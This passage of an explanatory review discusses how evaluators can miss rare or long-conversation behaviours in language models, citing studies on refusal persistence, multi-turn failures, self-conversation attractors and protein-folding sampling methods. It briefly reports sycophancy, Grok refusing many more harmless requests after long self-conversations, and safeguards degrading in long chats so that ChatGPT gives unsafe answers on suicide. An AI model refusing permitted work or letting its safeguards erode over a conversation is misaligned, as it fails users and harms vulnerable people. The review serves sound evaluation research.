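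Samples from a search for one kind of harm can also give poor estimates for a broader kind. In another TinyStories test, Liu and colleagues used each method to search for very toxic stories, then reused the samples to estimate the probability of a broader class that included milder ones. Two methods that had learned to produce very toxic stories, one of them Angell's, underestimated that probability by about 60 percent. Weighted ensemble was typically off by 1 or 2 percent when it used the model's activations, because it had never changed how the model writes.

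Liu and colleagues also tried weighted ensemble on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using harmful requests from the benchmark that Angell and colleagues used. For three kinds of request to Llama, the estimates from 1,024 samples differed from the reference values by 14 to 26 percent on average, less than those of the competing methods. But these behaviours were not very rare, with reference probabilities of 0.25 to 3.8 percent. Even at 0.25 percent, 1,024 direct completions would include at least one harmful completion 92 percent of the time. The experiment shows that the method runs on models of this size, but it provides little evidence of how well the method would work for a behaviour that appears once in a million answers.

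None of these groups tested a leading commercial model. Angell's method and the better version of weighted ensemble need access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. Dorman's chain and weighted ensemble with a simple score need only text, but they depend entirely on a good proxy.

The tests also cover only single answers. Angell and colleagues describe an extension to conversations but have not tested it. In this extension, a second model plays the user, and the weight of a conversation is the product of the weights of its turns. If the weight of each turn varies by a factor of two, the weight of a 20-turn conversation can vary by a factor of about a million, so a handful of conversations could dominate the estimate.

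## Do conversations and agent runs settle into states that they seldom leave?

Separate answers to the same prompt are independent, but in a conversation the model's input includes its own earlier replies, so an early reply can influence all the later ones. An agent's input likewise includes a record of its previous actions and their results. Conversations and agent runs are therefore chains of dependent steps, like protein simulations, and can stay in one state for a long time.

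Researchers have measured this persistence in several kinds of runs. In the clearest cases, nearly every long run of a given model ends in the same state. There is much less evidence that a single model has several end states and rarely moves between them, as trapping would require.

### How a run becomes a chain

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, describes a run with two rules. Let X_t be the text that the model can see at step t, and Y_t the text that it writes:

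Y_t is drawn from p( · | X_t)

X_{t+1} = update(X_t, Y_t)

The first rule comes from the model and the second from the software around it. Chat software normally appends each reply and the user's next message to the transcript. Some programs instead ask for a summary and replace the transcript with it. Many agents keep the original task and the latest results but shorten the rest. A model may therefore stay in a state under one update rule but leave it under another, just as the sampler of four-letter strings met a barrier with some moves but not with others.

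A growing transcript never returns to an earlier text, so a "state" has to mean a class of transcripts, such as all those that end in a refusal. Researchers define these classes with keyword lists, a judge model or embeddings (lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts). The number of states they find depends partly on which method they use.

Separate runs are still independent of each other. If 3 percent of conversations of a given length end in some behaviour, each new conversation of that length has a 3 percent chance of showing it, even if the behaviour is hard to reach from the middle of another conversation. An evaluator can miss the behaviour by stopping too early, by relying on one very long conversation, or by continuing every conversation from the same saved transcript.

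### One end state or several

Researchers call a pattern an attractor if repeated runs settle into it and return to it after small disturbances. The word covers two situations that require different tests.

In a hypothetical drifting model, every conversation begins normally and slides into the same odd state between turns 15 and 30. In a hypothetical forking model, four in five conversations go to state A on the first turn and the rest go to state B, and hardly any switch later. The table gives the chance that a test shows the drifting model's odd state and the chance that it shows the forking model's state B.

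| Test | Drifting model | Forking model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 fresh runs of 5 turns | 0% | 99% |
| 1 run of 60 turns | 100% | 20% |
| 1 run of 1,000 turns | 100% | little more than 20% |
| 20 fresh runs of 60 turns | 100% | 99% |

Only the forking model can trap a run. The drifting model resembles a protein that folds down a funnel. Every chain reaches the bottom, and a simulation misses the folded state only if it is shorter than the folding time. To show that a model forks, a researcher needs evidence that runs under the same conditions end in different states and rarely pass between them.

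### How long a refusal lasts

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) directly measured transitions between states. They asked three open models, with between 8 and 20 billion weights, one test question after another in the same conversation. Each model had 100 conversations of 20 turns for each test set. Decoding was greedy, so the variation came from the questions and the history. The group used keyword matching to mark each answer for one behaviour, which was refusal, a wrong answer, or sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear). A manual check found that the marking was wrong 6.5 percent of the time.

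Let a be the probability that a refusal follows a refusal, and b the probability that an ordinary answer follows an ordinary answer. If history has no effect, a + b equals 1. Otherwise, the number

λ = a + b − 1

measures how much one answer affects the next. Compare a conversation in which the model has just refused with one in which it has just answered. On the next turn, the probability of a refusal differs between them by a − (1 − b), which is λ. If only the latest answer matters, the difference after n turns is λ^n.

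In the main experiment, the group put similar questions next to each other, then repeated the experiment with the topics shuffled. In a third test, on Llama-3.1-8B only, they compared the model's answers to the same question when the preceding answers differed. The last column below adds up the percentages they report for that test.

| Behaviour and test set | a + b, similar questions in a row | a + b, shuffled topics | a + b, same question (Llama only) |
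|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user is right | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user is wrong | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Wrong answers, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Wrong answers, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

The first column mixes the influence of history with the effect of similar questions appearing together. A model with no memory would still refuse several times in a row if it got several questions about explosives in a row. Holding the question fixed removes that second effect, and most of the persistence of refusals disappears. The comparison is rough, because the first two columns average over three models and the last covers one model and a smaller set of questions. Still, history seems to have a real but modest influence, and the similarity of neighbouring questions seems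 to explain much of the rest.

Even the largest values of λ are far too low to indicate trapping. When λ is 0.58, the difference between the two conversations falls to 7 percentage points after five turns and to less than half a point after ten. On SORRY-Bench, a streak of refusals lasts about ten turns on average and a streak of ordinary answers about three, so a conversation of a hundred turns would switch between refusing and answering many times.

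Simhi and colleagues nonetheless describe the persistence as a geometric trap. They averaged the networks' internal activations at the start of refusals, did the same for ordinary answers, and measured the angle between the two averages. Across models and test sets, the angle had a positive correlation of 0.78 with a + b. But when they shuffled the topics, the angles stayed about the same while the persistence nearly vanished. So a wide angle alone doesn't keep a conversation in the same state, and changing the subject is enough to let it leave.

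They also tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, leaving out refusals because the companies' own filters would have interfered. The sums ranged from 0.99 to 1.40, much like those of the open models.

### Wrong turns that last until the end

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split 600 instructions from standard tests of programming, mathematics, writing and similar tasks into pieces. They split a school problem about snowballs into five messages containing the question, some background, the number made per hour, the number needed and the number that melt. A second model simulated the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The group ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, ten for each combination of model, instruction and format.

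Scores were 39 percent lower on average than when the model got the whole instruction at once. The cutting itself did little harm, since models that got all the pieces in a single message kept 95 percent of their usual score. Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The score that a model reached in its best runs of an instruction fell by only 16 percent, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. (Best and worst here mean the 90th and 10th percentiles of the ten runs.)

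Models often guessed the missing details, gave a full answer too soon and then built on it. In the programming and mathematics tasks, conversations had an average score of 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth, and 64.4 when it waited until the final fifth. Harder problems may explain part of that difference, if models tend to answer them too early.

A better test of persistence is to give the model all the information again at the end, with the transcript still in view.

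| Average score on four tasks | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then everything repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The repetition recovered only about half of the loss. The final message contained everything the model needed, so the earlier turns must have caused the rest.

Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to showing a split in ordinary use. Runs of the same instruction separate into good and bad ones, and the bad ones mostly fail to recover. However, the conversations ended when the user had no more pieces of the instruction to give, so they don't show whether a bad run would have recovered in another ten turns. In the tasks with a single right answer, they also ended as soon as the model got it right, so the study could not detect runs that would have gone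 from right to wrong.

Evaluators can find these failures with ordinary sampling. If 40 percent of conversations go wrong, a sample of five new ones will include at least one failure 92 percent of the time. A test that puts the whole instruction in one message will miss them, because it doesn't create the conditions in which they occur.

The persistence isn't a fixed property of language models either. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models keep their abilities but misread what the user wants. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) report in *Found in Conversation* that even leading models still do worse when an instruction arrives gradually over a conversation than when it arrives in one message. They trained several small models to answer in the gradual conversation as they would have answered the full instruction,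 which brought the models to between 92 and 100 percent of their single-message scores.

### Models that talk to themselves

The best-known attractor in a language model appeared when Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other freely. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), which summarises the company's 2025 system card and later analyses, reports that in more than 90 percent of these conversations the copies discussed philosophy, then thanked each other at length, and finally exchanged symbols and very short spiritual phrases. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. One proposed explanation is that each copy responds with slightly more warmth than it received, so a small initial tendency grows with every turn.

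In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) tested whether newer models do the same. For each of seven models, they ran five 60-message conversations between two copies of the model. A prompt gave both copies complete freedom, and each conversation opened with "Hello!". Another model sorted the results into six phases, and the last two count as spiritual bliss.

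Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached that state within the first 30 messages and stayed in it. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases. One Grok conversation was still about the appeals in an imaginary flood lawsuit when it ended. The group did not run such conversations with the two most capable models in its sample, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

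For the four models that reach it, this is a common end state, like that of the drifting model. It will usually appear in a single conversation of 60 messages but probably never in a thousand single answers. The sorting is imperfect because a finished conversation that continues with repeated goodbyes looks much like the last phase. Lopez-Sola and colleagues therefore counted the last phase only if the conversation had already spent some time in the later phases.

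A smaller experiment with DeepSeek V4 Flash suggests that the same model can also end up in other states. The group kept the prompt but replaced "Hello!" with an arithmetic problem. All five conversations that opened with "Hello!" reached spiritual bliss, but none of the three that opened with the arithmetic problem did. If the opening had no effect, the chance of a split this clean would be 1 in 56.

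This resembles Baker and Agard's test for a trapped protein, in which the final state depends on the starting point. But while a protein simulation leaves its first conformation behind, the arithmetic problem stays in the transcript, and the model rereads it every turn. The problem is therefore both a starting point and a lasting condition, like a change of solvent. Sixty messages are also too few to show whether the arithmetic conversations would have drifted into spiritual bliss later.

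Long conversations can change other behaviour too. Grok 4.3 refused about six times as many harmless requests after talking with a copy of itself as it did without such a conversation, whether or not the conversation had reached spiritual bliss. A test that puts each request in a new chat would miss most of those refusals. DeepSeek became less likely to help with harmful requests, but this also happened after the arithmetic conversations, so the spiritual content may have contributed little to the change.

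Ko and Geiping looked for end states in debates. Two copies of a model argued for and against a controversial statement for 20 turns, on each of 20 topics (Claude Opus 4.5 ran for 10 turns, to save money). Ko and Geiping turned each reply into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average embedding for its topic. The two copies' embeddings began close together and moved apart towards separate regions. Repeating some debates with different random numbers led to similar regions, and so did giving both speakers a neutral role.

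To measure how distinct these regions were, they calculated a separation score for each model. It is the average squared distance from the model's final replies to those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the model's own final replies, meaning their average squared distance from their centre. The scores ran from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and Ko and Geiping take any score above 1 as a sign of separation. But the definition can be rewritten as

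separation score = 1 + (spread of the other model + squared distance between the two centres) / (spread of the model itself)

The score is therefore above 1 whatever the data, and two sets of replies that coincide exactly would score 2. Four of the eight models score less than 2. The scores alone don't establish separate regions, so the evidence for them has to come from the paths, the repeated runs and some recognisable habits. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, commented on the conversation itself far more than the others, averaging 0.33 on a judge's scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5.

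If the regions are real, they show that each model has its own end state. That isn't evidence that any one model has several wells, since a user's conversation with Claude won't get stuck in Gemini's region. The end state also depends on the partner. When two different models debated, their final replies were 24 percent closer together on average than when each debated its own copy. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way towards its partners' usual regions, and Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way. The behaviour an evaluator sees when testing a model only against its copy may therefore change with another partner.

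*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) describes loops in which a model repeatedly paraphrases its own latest output, without seeing any earlier text. The output soon alternates between two versions. These loops probably have many separate end states, but the instruction creates that separation, since a paraphrase of a text about rivers should still be about rivers. The experiment shows that a model can get stuck even without a growing transcript, but it gives little evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary work.

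### Pushing a run out of its state

An attractor should also pull a run back after a disturbance, and Kaplanski's experiments test this. They come closest so far to measuring a barrier in a language model. But Kaplanski worked alone and tested only two small OpenAI models, gpt-4o-mini and, in a partial repeat, gpt-4.1-nano.

In the main experiment, the model continued its own text for 30 steps, and Kaplanski inserted a passage of 5 to 400 tokens partway through. Each passage read like a natural continuation but came from a different line of text. He used embeddings to sort the runs into clusters and compared each disturbed run with an undisturbed one from the same prompt.

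Inserting about 40 tokens, or two sentences, was enough for half of the runs to finish in a different cluster from their undisturbed partners, and inserting 400 tokens raised this to 67 percent. However, because the model samples its words at random, two undisturbed runs from the same prompt also finished in different clusters about 35 percent of the time. The insertion therefore added at most 32 percentage points. Off-topic passages added nothing measurable, so the content of the text mattered more than its length.

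Kaplanski then measured how often the change lasted by counting the runs that moved to a new cluster at the insertion and were still outside their original cluster at the end. A stricter count included only the runs that were still in the cluster they had first moved to. He compared a loop that kept only the last 12,000 characters with one that kept everything.

| Inserted text | Memory | Moved and ended outside the original cluster | Moved and stayed in the new cluster |
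|---|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens | last 12,000 characters | 36% | 16% |
| 400 tokens | everything | about 50% | less than 50% |
| 1,500 tokens | everything | 75–80% | 51% |
| 3,000 tokens | everything | 75–80% | 41% |

The larger dose probably did not cause the fall from 51 to 41 percent in the last column. When Kaplanski continued the runs for another 50 steps, the figures moved to 53 and 46 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

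With a short memory, the model could no longer see the inserted text after 10 to 15 steps. If the text had pushed runs over a barrier into a second deep well, they should have stayed there once it was gone, but few did. With full memory, the model could read the text until the end of the run. This is like holding a protein in a new shape, which it would keep whether or not the shape was stable. The high figures for full memory therefore show that the text's influence lasts while the model can read it, but not whether there is a second well.

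Kaplanski measures barrier height as the number of tokens needed to move half of the runs permanently, and notes that this is not a thermodynamic quantity. A protein's barrier determines how long the protein stays in a well undisturbed, whereas the token count measures how large a disturbance is needed to move a run out of a loop. A run might resist a disturbance but still leave the loop without one.

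The 35 percent of undisturbed pairs that diverged are more relevant to whether a test misses something. If there were only two end clusters, a 77 to 23 percent split between them would produce that much disagreement. The runs might fork early and then stay in one cluster, as in the forking model, or they might keep moving between clusters, in which case there would be no trap. The final clusters look the same either way, so one would have to follow individual runs and count how often they cross between clusters. In both cases, a single run poorly represents what the model does, and ten fresh runs would miss the rarer of two such clusters about 8 percent of the time.

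In loops that replace the whole text at each step, the inserted passage became the new text. Nearly every run switched, but this isn't evidence that the model is easier to redirect in these loops. When Kaplanski showed the model the passage once without letting it replace the text, only 12 to 32 percent of the runs switched.

None of these experiments used an agent working with real files and tools. An agent that summarises its old work might lose a misleading message, as the short-memory loops did. But if it had already acted on the message by changing a file or deleting a test, that change would remain. On the other hand, a failed test or an error message gives an agent new information from outside, which a model talking to a copy of itself never gets.

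## Can many short tests replace a few long ones?

If a state takes thousands of steps to reach, a tester can look for it in one long run or in many short runs with the same total number of steps. Many computers can work on short runs at once. Whether short runs find the same states as a long run depends on how a run reaches those states. Protein researchers argued about this in the early 2000s, after one group began to replace long simulations with thousands of short ones.

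### Folding times from runs too short to fold

In 2000, Vijay Pande's group at Stanford University launched Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers. A processor of the time could simulate about one nanosecond of a protein's motion per day, but even the fastest proteins take tens of microseconds to fold. The volunteers' computers, mostly connected by modem, communicated too slowly to share one long simulation, but each could run its own short one.

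Pande, Baker and colleagues (2003), in *Atomistic Protein Folding Simulations on the Submillisecond Time Scale*, justify this with the exponential waiting times described earlier for a single barrier. In a run much shorter than the mean folding time, the chance of folding is roughly the run's length divided by that mean. In their example, a protein takes 10,000 nanoseconds to fold on average, and they run 10,000 simulations of 30 nanoseconds each. Each run has a 0.3 percent chance of folding, so the protein should fold in about 30 of them. This works because a chain spends nearly all of its folding time waiting in the unfolded well, crosses the barrier quickly, and is as likely to cross in the first 30 nanoseconds as in any later 30.

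The same rule gives an estimate of the folding time from the number of runs that folded. For a small hairpin-shaped piece of protein, 8 of 2,700 runs folded within 14 nanoseconds. The mean folding time is therefore about 2,700 × 14 / 8 nanoseconds, or 4.7 microseconds. The standard error is large, at 1.7 microseconds, because only 8 runs folded.

The group also tried the method on BBA5, a designed protein of 23 residues. In one set of 9,000 runs, each 20 nanoseconds long, 16 chains had folded by the end. The group used all of its runs to predict a mean folding time of about 6 microseconds at room temperature, and laser experiments gave 7.5 ± 3.5 microseconds. The agreement is a little less impressive than it looks, because the prediction ranged from 3 to 13 microseconds depending on how closely a chain had to match the known structure to count as folded.

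### Why the early arrivals may be unusual

The chemist Alan Fersht objected in 2002 that folding is not a single step. If a chain has to make earlier changes before it can cross the main barrier, hardly any chains fold during an initial lag. Runs that end during this lag show folding only in chains that got through the early steps unusually fast or skipped them, and these may fold by a route that most chains don't take.

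Paci, Cavalli and colleagues (2003), in *Analysis of the distributed computing approach*, tested this on a 20-residue peptide. It folds fast enough that they could measure its equilibrium behaviour with ordinary simulations and check the short runs against it. The short runs gave the correct folding rate once they were longer than about a hundredth of the mean folding time. But the fastest chains folded by high-energy routes that are unlikely at equilibrium, forming both hairpins almost at once without first settling into the usual unfolded state. The method could therefore give the right rate but a misleading picture of how folding happens.

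Pande's group knew about the problem of several barriers from the start. In 2001, Michael Shirts and Pande calculated that when a run has to cross two barriers in a row, using M independent runs speeds up the first arrival by less than a factor of M. The loss is greatest when the two crossings are about equally slow. They proposed restarting the other runs from the new position whenever one run crosses a barrier, which restores the full M-fold speedup.

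To do this, the program has to recognise a crossing when it happens. The group looked for a sudden surge in the energy's fluctuations. Pande and colleagues call this the method's greatest weakness, since a false detection could invalidate a set of simulations that took a lot of computing. They also argue that the restarts were probably unnecessary for their larger molecules. Experiments on most small proteins show the exponential waiting times expected from a single slow barrier, and in their simulations the only detected crossing usually came early, when the chain collapsed.

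Later results supported the critics on this point. Voelz, Pande and Bowman (2023), in *Folding@home*, acknowledge that even the simplest proteins have several intermediate states, some lasting much longer than a single run. The original assumption of one barrier between two states no longer held, so the group needed another way to combine its runs.

### Joining short runs through the states they share

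The replacement was the Markov state model, which *Markov State Models* (Husic and Pande, 2018) describes for a general audience. The researcher divides the conformations into states, records which state each run occupies at a fixed interval called the lag time, and counts how often a run in state x is in state y one lag time later. Dividing each count by the total for its starting state gives a table of transition probabilities. The researcher can use this table to calculate the populations of the states, the speed of slow changes and the likely routes between states.

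If one run goes from A to B and another from B to C, the model can join them at B and estimate how long it takes to get from A to C, even though neither run covers the whole path. This is valid only if the system is memoryless, meaning that its next move depends on its current state and not on how it got there. A run that starts in B then provides the same information about the next move as one that came from A. Researchers can therefore start new runs wherever the model's estimates are most uncertain, a method called adaptive sampling.

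The memoryless condition can be tested. Each slow process in the model has a number λ, the factor by which a difference between two starting points shrinks in one lag time. With a lag time of τ, the process has a timescale of

−τ / ln λ

If the model is memoryless, a longer lag time should give the same timescale. For a two-state model, λ is a + b − 1, the quantity used in the previous section to measure how persistent refusals are. With λ = 0.58 and a lag of one turn, the timescale is about 1.8 turns.

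The test went well for NTL9(1–39), a protein fragment of 39 residues that takes about a millisecond to fold. Voelz and his co-workers sorted their simulated conformations into 100,000 small groups and built models with lag times from 1 to 32 nanoseconds. At lag times beyond about 10 nanoseconds, the slowest timescale levelled off near 1 millisecond, close to the measured folding time. They saw only a few complete folding events, but they could use the model to piece together many routes from partial events. The two most direct routes accounted for only about 10 percent of the folding, so a researcher relying on a handful of complete runs could easily have mistaken one route for the usual one.

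A Markov state model still can't include a state that no run has visited. It can also go wrong if the researcher groups two conformations into one state when the protein rarely passes between them, because the model then ignores the barrier separating them. *What Markov state models can and cannot do* (Suárez, Wiewiora and colleagues) points out that grouping conformations and time steps limits which quantities a model can reproduce accurately. The method is still widely used, but specialists disagree about its limits. *LiveCoMS Roundtable* (Zuckerman, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) collects separate opinions from its developers, offers no consensus, and notes that some researchers want to extend or abandon the memoryless assumption.

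### A thousand short conversations or one long one

Suppose a language model has a state that takes 2,000 turns to reach on average, and an evaluator can afford 20,000 turns. If a single random step leads to the state, each turn has a 1 in 2,000 chance of taking it. A thousand fresh conversations of 20 turns should then produce

1,000 × (1 − exp(−20/2,000)) ≈ 10 arrivals

One conversation of 20,000 turns, restarted after each arrival, would also produce about 10.

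Now suppose that the conversation has to take two steps in order, each with a mean of 1,000 turns. The average arrival time is still 2,000 turns, but a short conversation must now fit both steps into 20 turns. If u is the length of the conversation divided by the mean time for one step, here 0.02, the chance of this is

1 − (1 + u) × exp(−u) ≈ u²/2 = 0.0002

A thousand conversations should therefore produce only about 0.2 arrivals. The table shows different ways to divide the same 20,000 turns, assuming that the evaluator starts over after each arrival.

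| How the evaluator uses 20,000 turns | Expected arrivals, one step | Expected arrivals, two steps | Chance of missing the two-step state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 conversations of 20 turns | 10 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 100 conversations of 200 turns | 10 | 1.8 | 17% |
| 10 conversations of 2,000 turns | 10 | 7.5 | 0.01% |
| 1 conversation of 20,000 turns | 10 | 9.8 | less than 0.01% |

An evaluator who assumed a single step would also estimate a mean arrival time of 100,000 turns from an average of 0.2 arrivals in 20,000 turns, which is 50 times the true value. With three equal steps and the same overall mean, the short conversations would produce only about 0.004 arrivals on average.

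The number of steps matters less if all but one are quick. If the first step takes 5 turns on average and the second takes 1,995, the thousand short conversations produce about 7.5 arrivals, because most conversations finish the first step with turns left for the second. This is probably why runs lasting a hundredth of the folding time were long enough for Paci's peptide. A hundredth can't serve as a general rule, though, because 20 turns is also a hundredth of 2,000 and is far too short when there are two equally slow steps.

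A long conversation can get stuck before it reaches the state of interest, a problem Shirts and Pande also found in their calculations for proteins. Suppose that on each turn an ordinary conversation has a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching the state and a 1 in 100 chance of entering an endless exchange of goodbyes. A single conversation then has only about a 5 percent chance of reaching the state, however long it runs. A thousand fresh conversations of 20 turns would reach it about nine times. The restarts in the table don't help because they happen only after a conversation reaches the state.

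An evaluator that can recognise the halfway point can find the two-step state more efficiently. Suppose the first 10,000 turns go to 500 fresh conversations of 20 turns each. About ten will take the first step. The evaluator saves those transcripts and spends another 10,000 turns on 500 continuations of 20 turns, each starting from a saved transcript chosen at random. About ten of these should take the second step. The estimated mean time is therefore about 1,000 turns for each step, and the sum gives the correct mean arrival time of 2,000 turns, although no conversation has run for more than 40.

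This approach borrows the method of Markov state models, including the assumption that the next step depends only on the present state. A protein's next move depends on its present conformation and surroundings, but a language model's next output also depends on the earlier messages in the transcript. Two conversations that a grader puts in the same halfway state may therefore continue differently because their earlier messages differ. In Kaplanski's experiments, for example, inserted text kept its influence as long as the model could read it. A researcher could check for this by grouping the saved transcripts by their earlier content and comparing how often each group takes the second step.

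### Reasoning as a series of hard steps

Many language models work through a problem step by step in writing before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats this as movement between wells. Each state in the mathematical model is a statement, such as a line of algebra. Easy steps, such as rearranging an equation, connect statements within a cluster, or well, while hard steps, such as applying the right theorem, connect different clusters and have a low probability.

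They make four assumptions:

- Easy steps quickly spread the chain over its cluster, where it visits every statement about equally often.
- Each cluster has only a few exits, with at most one hard step between any two clusters. The probability of taking a hard step from the statement where it begins is about ε.
- The average problem needs a number of hard steps roughly proportional to the number of clusters.
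- From any cluster, the chain has a reasonable chance of getting to any other, directly or through others, before it returns to its starting point.

Let K be the number of clusters and M the size of the largest, with all of them similar in size. When ε is small enough, the expected number of steps to the answer is of the order of

K × M / ε

apart from logarithmic factors. The chain spends about 1/M of its time at a statement with an exit and leaves from there with probability ε, so each hard step takes about M/ε steps. The chain has to make about K of them.

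Suppose there are five clusters of ten statements and ε is 1 in 1,000. Ignoring constants, each hard step takes about 10,000 steps, so a problem that needs five takes about 50,000. If a length limit cuts every chain off after 1,000 steps, a chain makes 0.1 hard steps on average, and its chance of making at least five is about 1 in 13 million. Fifty such chains use the same 50,000 steps, but almost certainly all of them will fail. In this model, drawing more answers can't make up for a length limit that is far too short.

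Kim and colleagues propose a search that resembles the restarts in protein simulation. Several chains start from the same statement and explore its cluster, and then the program records the first step that takes each chain outside it. Repeating this from many starting points finds the hard steps between clusters with high probability, and takes about as much computation as solving one problem without the search. Further training can then make those steps more likely, which shortens later attempts. The search has to explore each cluster well enough to detect when a chain has left it, because low probability alone doesn't distinguish a hard step from an improbable step within a cluster.

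Kim and colleagues call this a toy model, and their results are theorems rather than measurements of a language model. In the toy model, each statement depends only on the one before it, whereas a real language model can reread its earlier work, which might help it avoid a failed approach or lead it to repeat one. The theory also assumes that the chain can always leave a cluster eventually, and it includes no limit on length and no outside information, such as the result of running a program. It shows how ordinary reasoning steps could produce long arrival times, but it doesn't give the values of K, M and ε for a particular model.

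### Does length itself change behaviour?

A behaviour can seem specific to long conversations even if length has no effect on the model. Suppose every turn carries the same 0.1 percent risk of the behaviour. It would then appear in about 2 percent of 20-turn conversations and about 18 percent of 200-turn conversations. Short tests would measure this risk well. Long tests are necessary only if the risk per turn rises as the conversation goes on.

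The risk per turn can rise because the transcript is long or because of what it contains. People who talk to a chatbot for hours also differ from those who ask one question, so simply comparing long and short conversations in real use can't separate these causes.

An early public case was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him during a long conversation in February 2023. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke it into answers outside its intended tone. It explained that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Only the first explanation is about length, but Microsoft soon limited sessions to five turns, which would have reduced the problem under either one.

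OpenAI reported a similar weakness in ChatGPT in August 2025. It said the safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. In its example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it may give an answer that goes against its safeguards. This is good evidence that a test of first replies can miss a serious failure. However, OpenAI gave no failure rates by conversation length and did not compare these conversations with equally long ones about other subjects. The user's later messages may also differ greatly from the first.

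Long agent runs allow closer control. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), from Andon Labs, models managed a simulated vending-machine business over runs of more than 20 million tokens. Every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for example after it misread a delivery schedule, and the models rarely recovered. The failures had no clear connection with when the transcript became too long for the model to read at once, which suggests that particular mistakes mattered more than a simple memory limit.

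Sinha and colleagues separated the two causes more directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a long series of simple additions and replaced the models' earlier answers with histories of equal length but with different numbers of errors. Models answered less accurately when the history contained more errors. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy late in the task was below its starting level, so length had some effect of its own. Models that reasoned before each answer were much less affected by earlier errors. These results concern accuracy in arithmetic, and safeguards might respond differently.

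Lopez-Sola and colleagues also ran conversations of equal length, sixty messages each, between copies of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Whether a conversation reached spiritual bliss depended on its opening message, so sixty messages alone were not enough to produce it. The model was less willing to help with harmful requests after either opening. This fits an effect of length better, but it could also come from something else the conversations shared, such as the prompt that gave both copies complete freedom.

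## Do barriers between trained networks affect what one network does?

Barriers may also exist in parameter space, the space of a network's possible weights. Physicists have compared this space with the landscapes of glasses and proteins. Its barriers can influence which network a training run produces, but they can't cause tests of the finished network to miss a behaviour, because testing doesn't change the weights.

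### Training as a noisy descent

The loss L(θ) measures how badly a network with weights θ performs on its training data. For a language model, it is usually the average of −ln p over the tokens of the training text, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the loss is the height of a landscape over parameter space, training is a walk downhill. At each step, the program measures the slope on a small random batch of examples and changes the weights slightly:

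new θ = θ − η × (slope of the loss on the batch)

The number η is the learning rate. This method, called stochastic gradient descent, is noisy because each batch gives a slightly different slope. To a first approximation, the noise acts like a temperature proportional to η/B, where B is the number of examples in a batch.

A network in training therefore resembles a protein or a glass, in that many variables change in small, noisy steps towards a lower loss or energy. In *High-dimensional random landscapes*, Ros (2025) calls a landscape rugged if its number of local minima grows exponentially with the number of variables. A local search for the lowest point should then be slow, because the minima trap it. Glasses are the standard example, since a liquid cooled quickly into a glass gets stuck well above its lowest energy. If the loss landscape were like this, training should regularly get stuck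 at poor solutions, but it often reaches almost perfect accuracy on the training data.

In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues (2018) tracked how far the weights of several image classifiers moved during training, and compared the results with a standard mathematical model of a glass. In both cases the movement slowed over time. The glass model stayed stuck above its lowest energy, but the networks' loss fell almost to its lowest possible value. It did so much sooner than it could have if the networks had needed to cross large barriers. They concluded that training slows down because the loss becomes flat in more and more directions. Only networks with too few weights for their data behaved like typical glasses.

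A later test gave a similarly mixed result. In *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024) trained image classifiers with a controlled amount of noise. They saw ageing at low temperatures but, unlike in a glass, no sign that the relaxation time became infinite at any temperature above zero. They also saw no caging, in which a particle's neighbours hold it in place.

### Paths between separately trained networks

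In 2018, two groups independently found that the low regions of the loss landscape are connected. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, used the nudged elastic band, a method from molecular simulation. They placed a row of points on the straight line between two trained image classifiers. Each point then moved downhill, but only at right angles to the path, so that it could not slide towards either end. The program added points wherever the loss was still high and repeated the process. Training loss stayed almost constant along the finished paths, and errors on new images increased only slightly. Garipov and colleagues reported the same finding soon afterwards.

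Networks can behave differently even with no barrier between them. In the more modern designs that Draxler's group tested, the sets of images that two connected networks got wrong overlapped by at most 70 percent.

The reverse is also possible. Consider a network with two hidden units:

f(x) = max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x)

With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, the output is the absolute value of x. Swapping the two weights gives the same outputs. Halfway along the straight line between these two settings, both weights are zero, so every output is zero. The line therefore crosses a barrier between two networks that behave identically.

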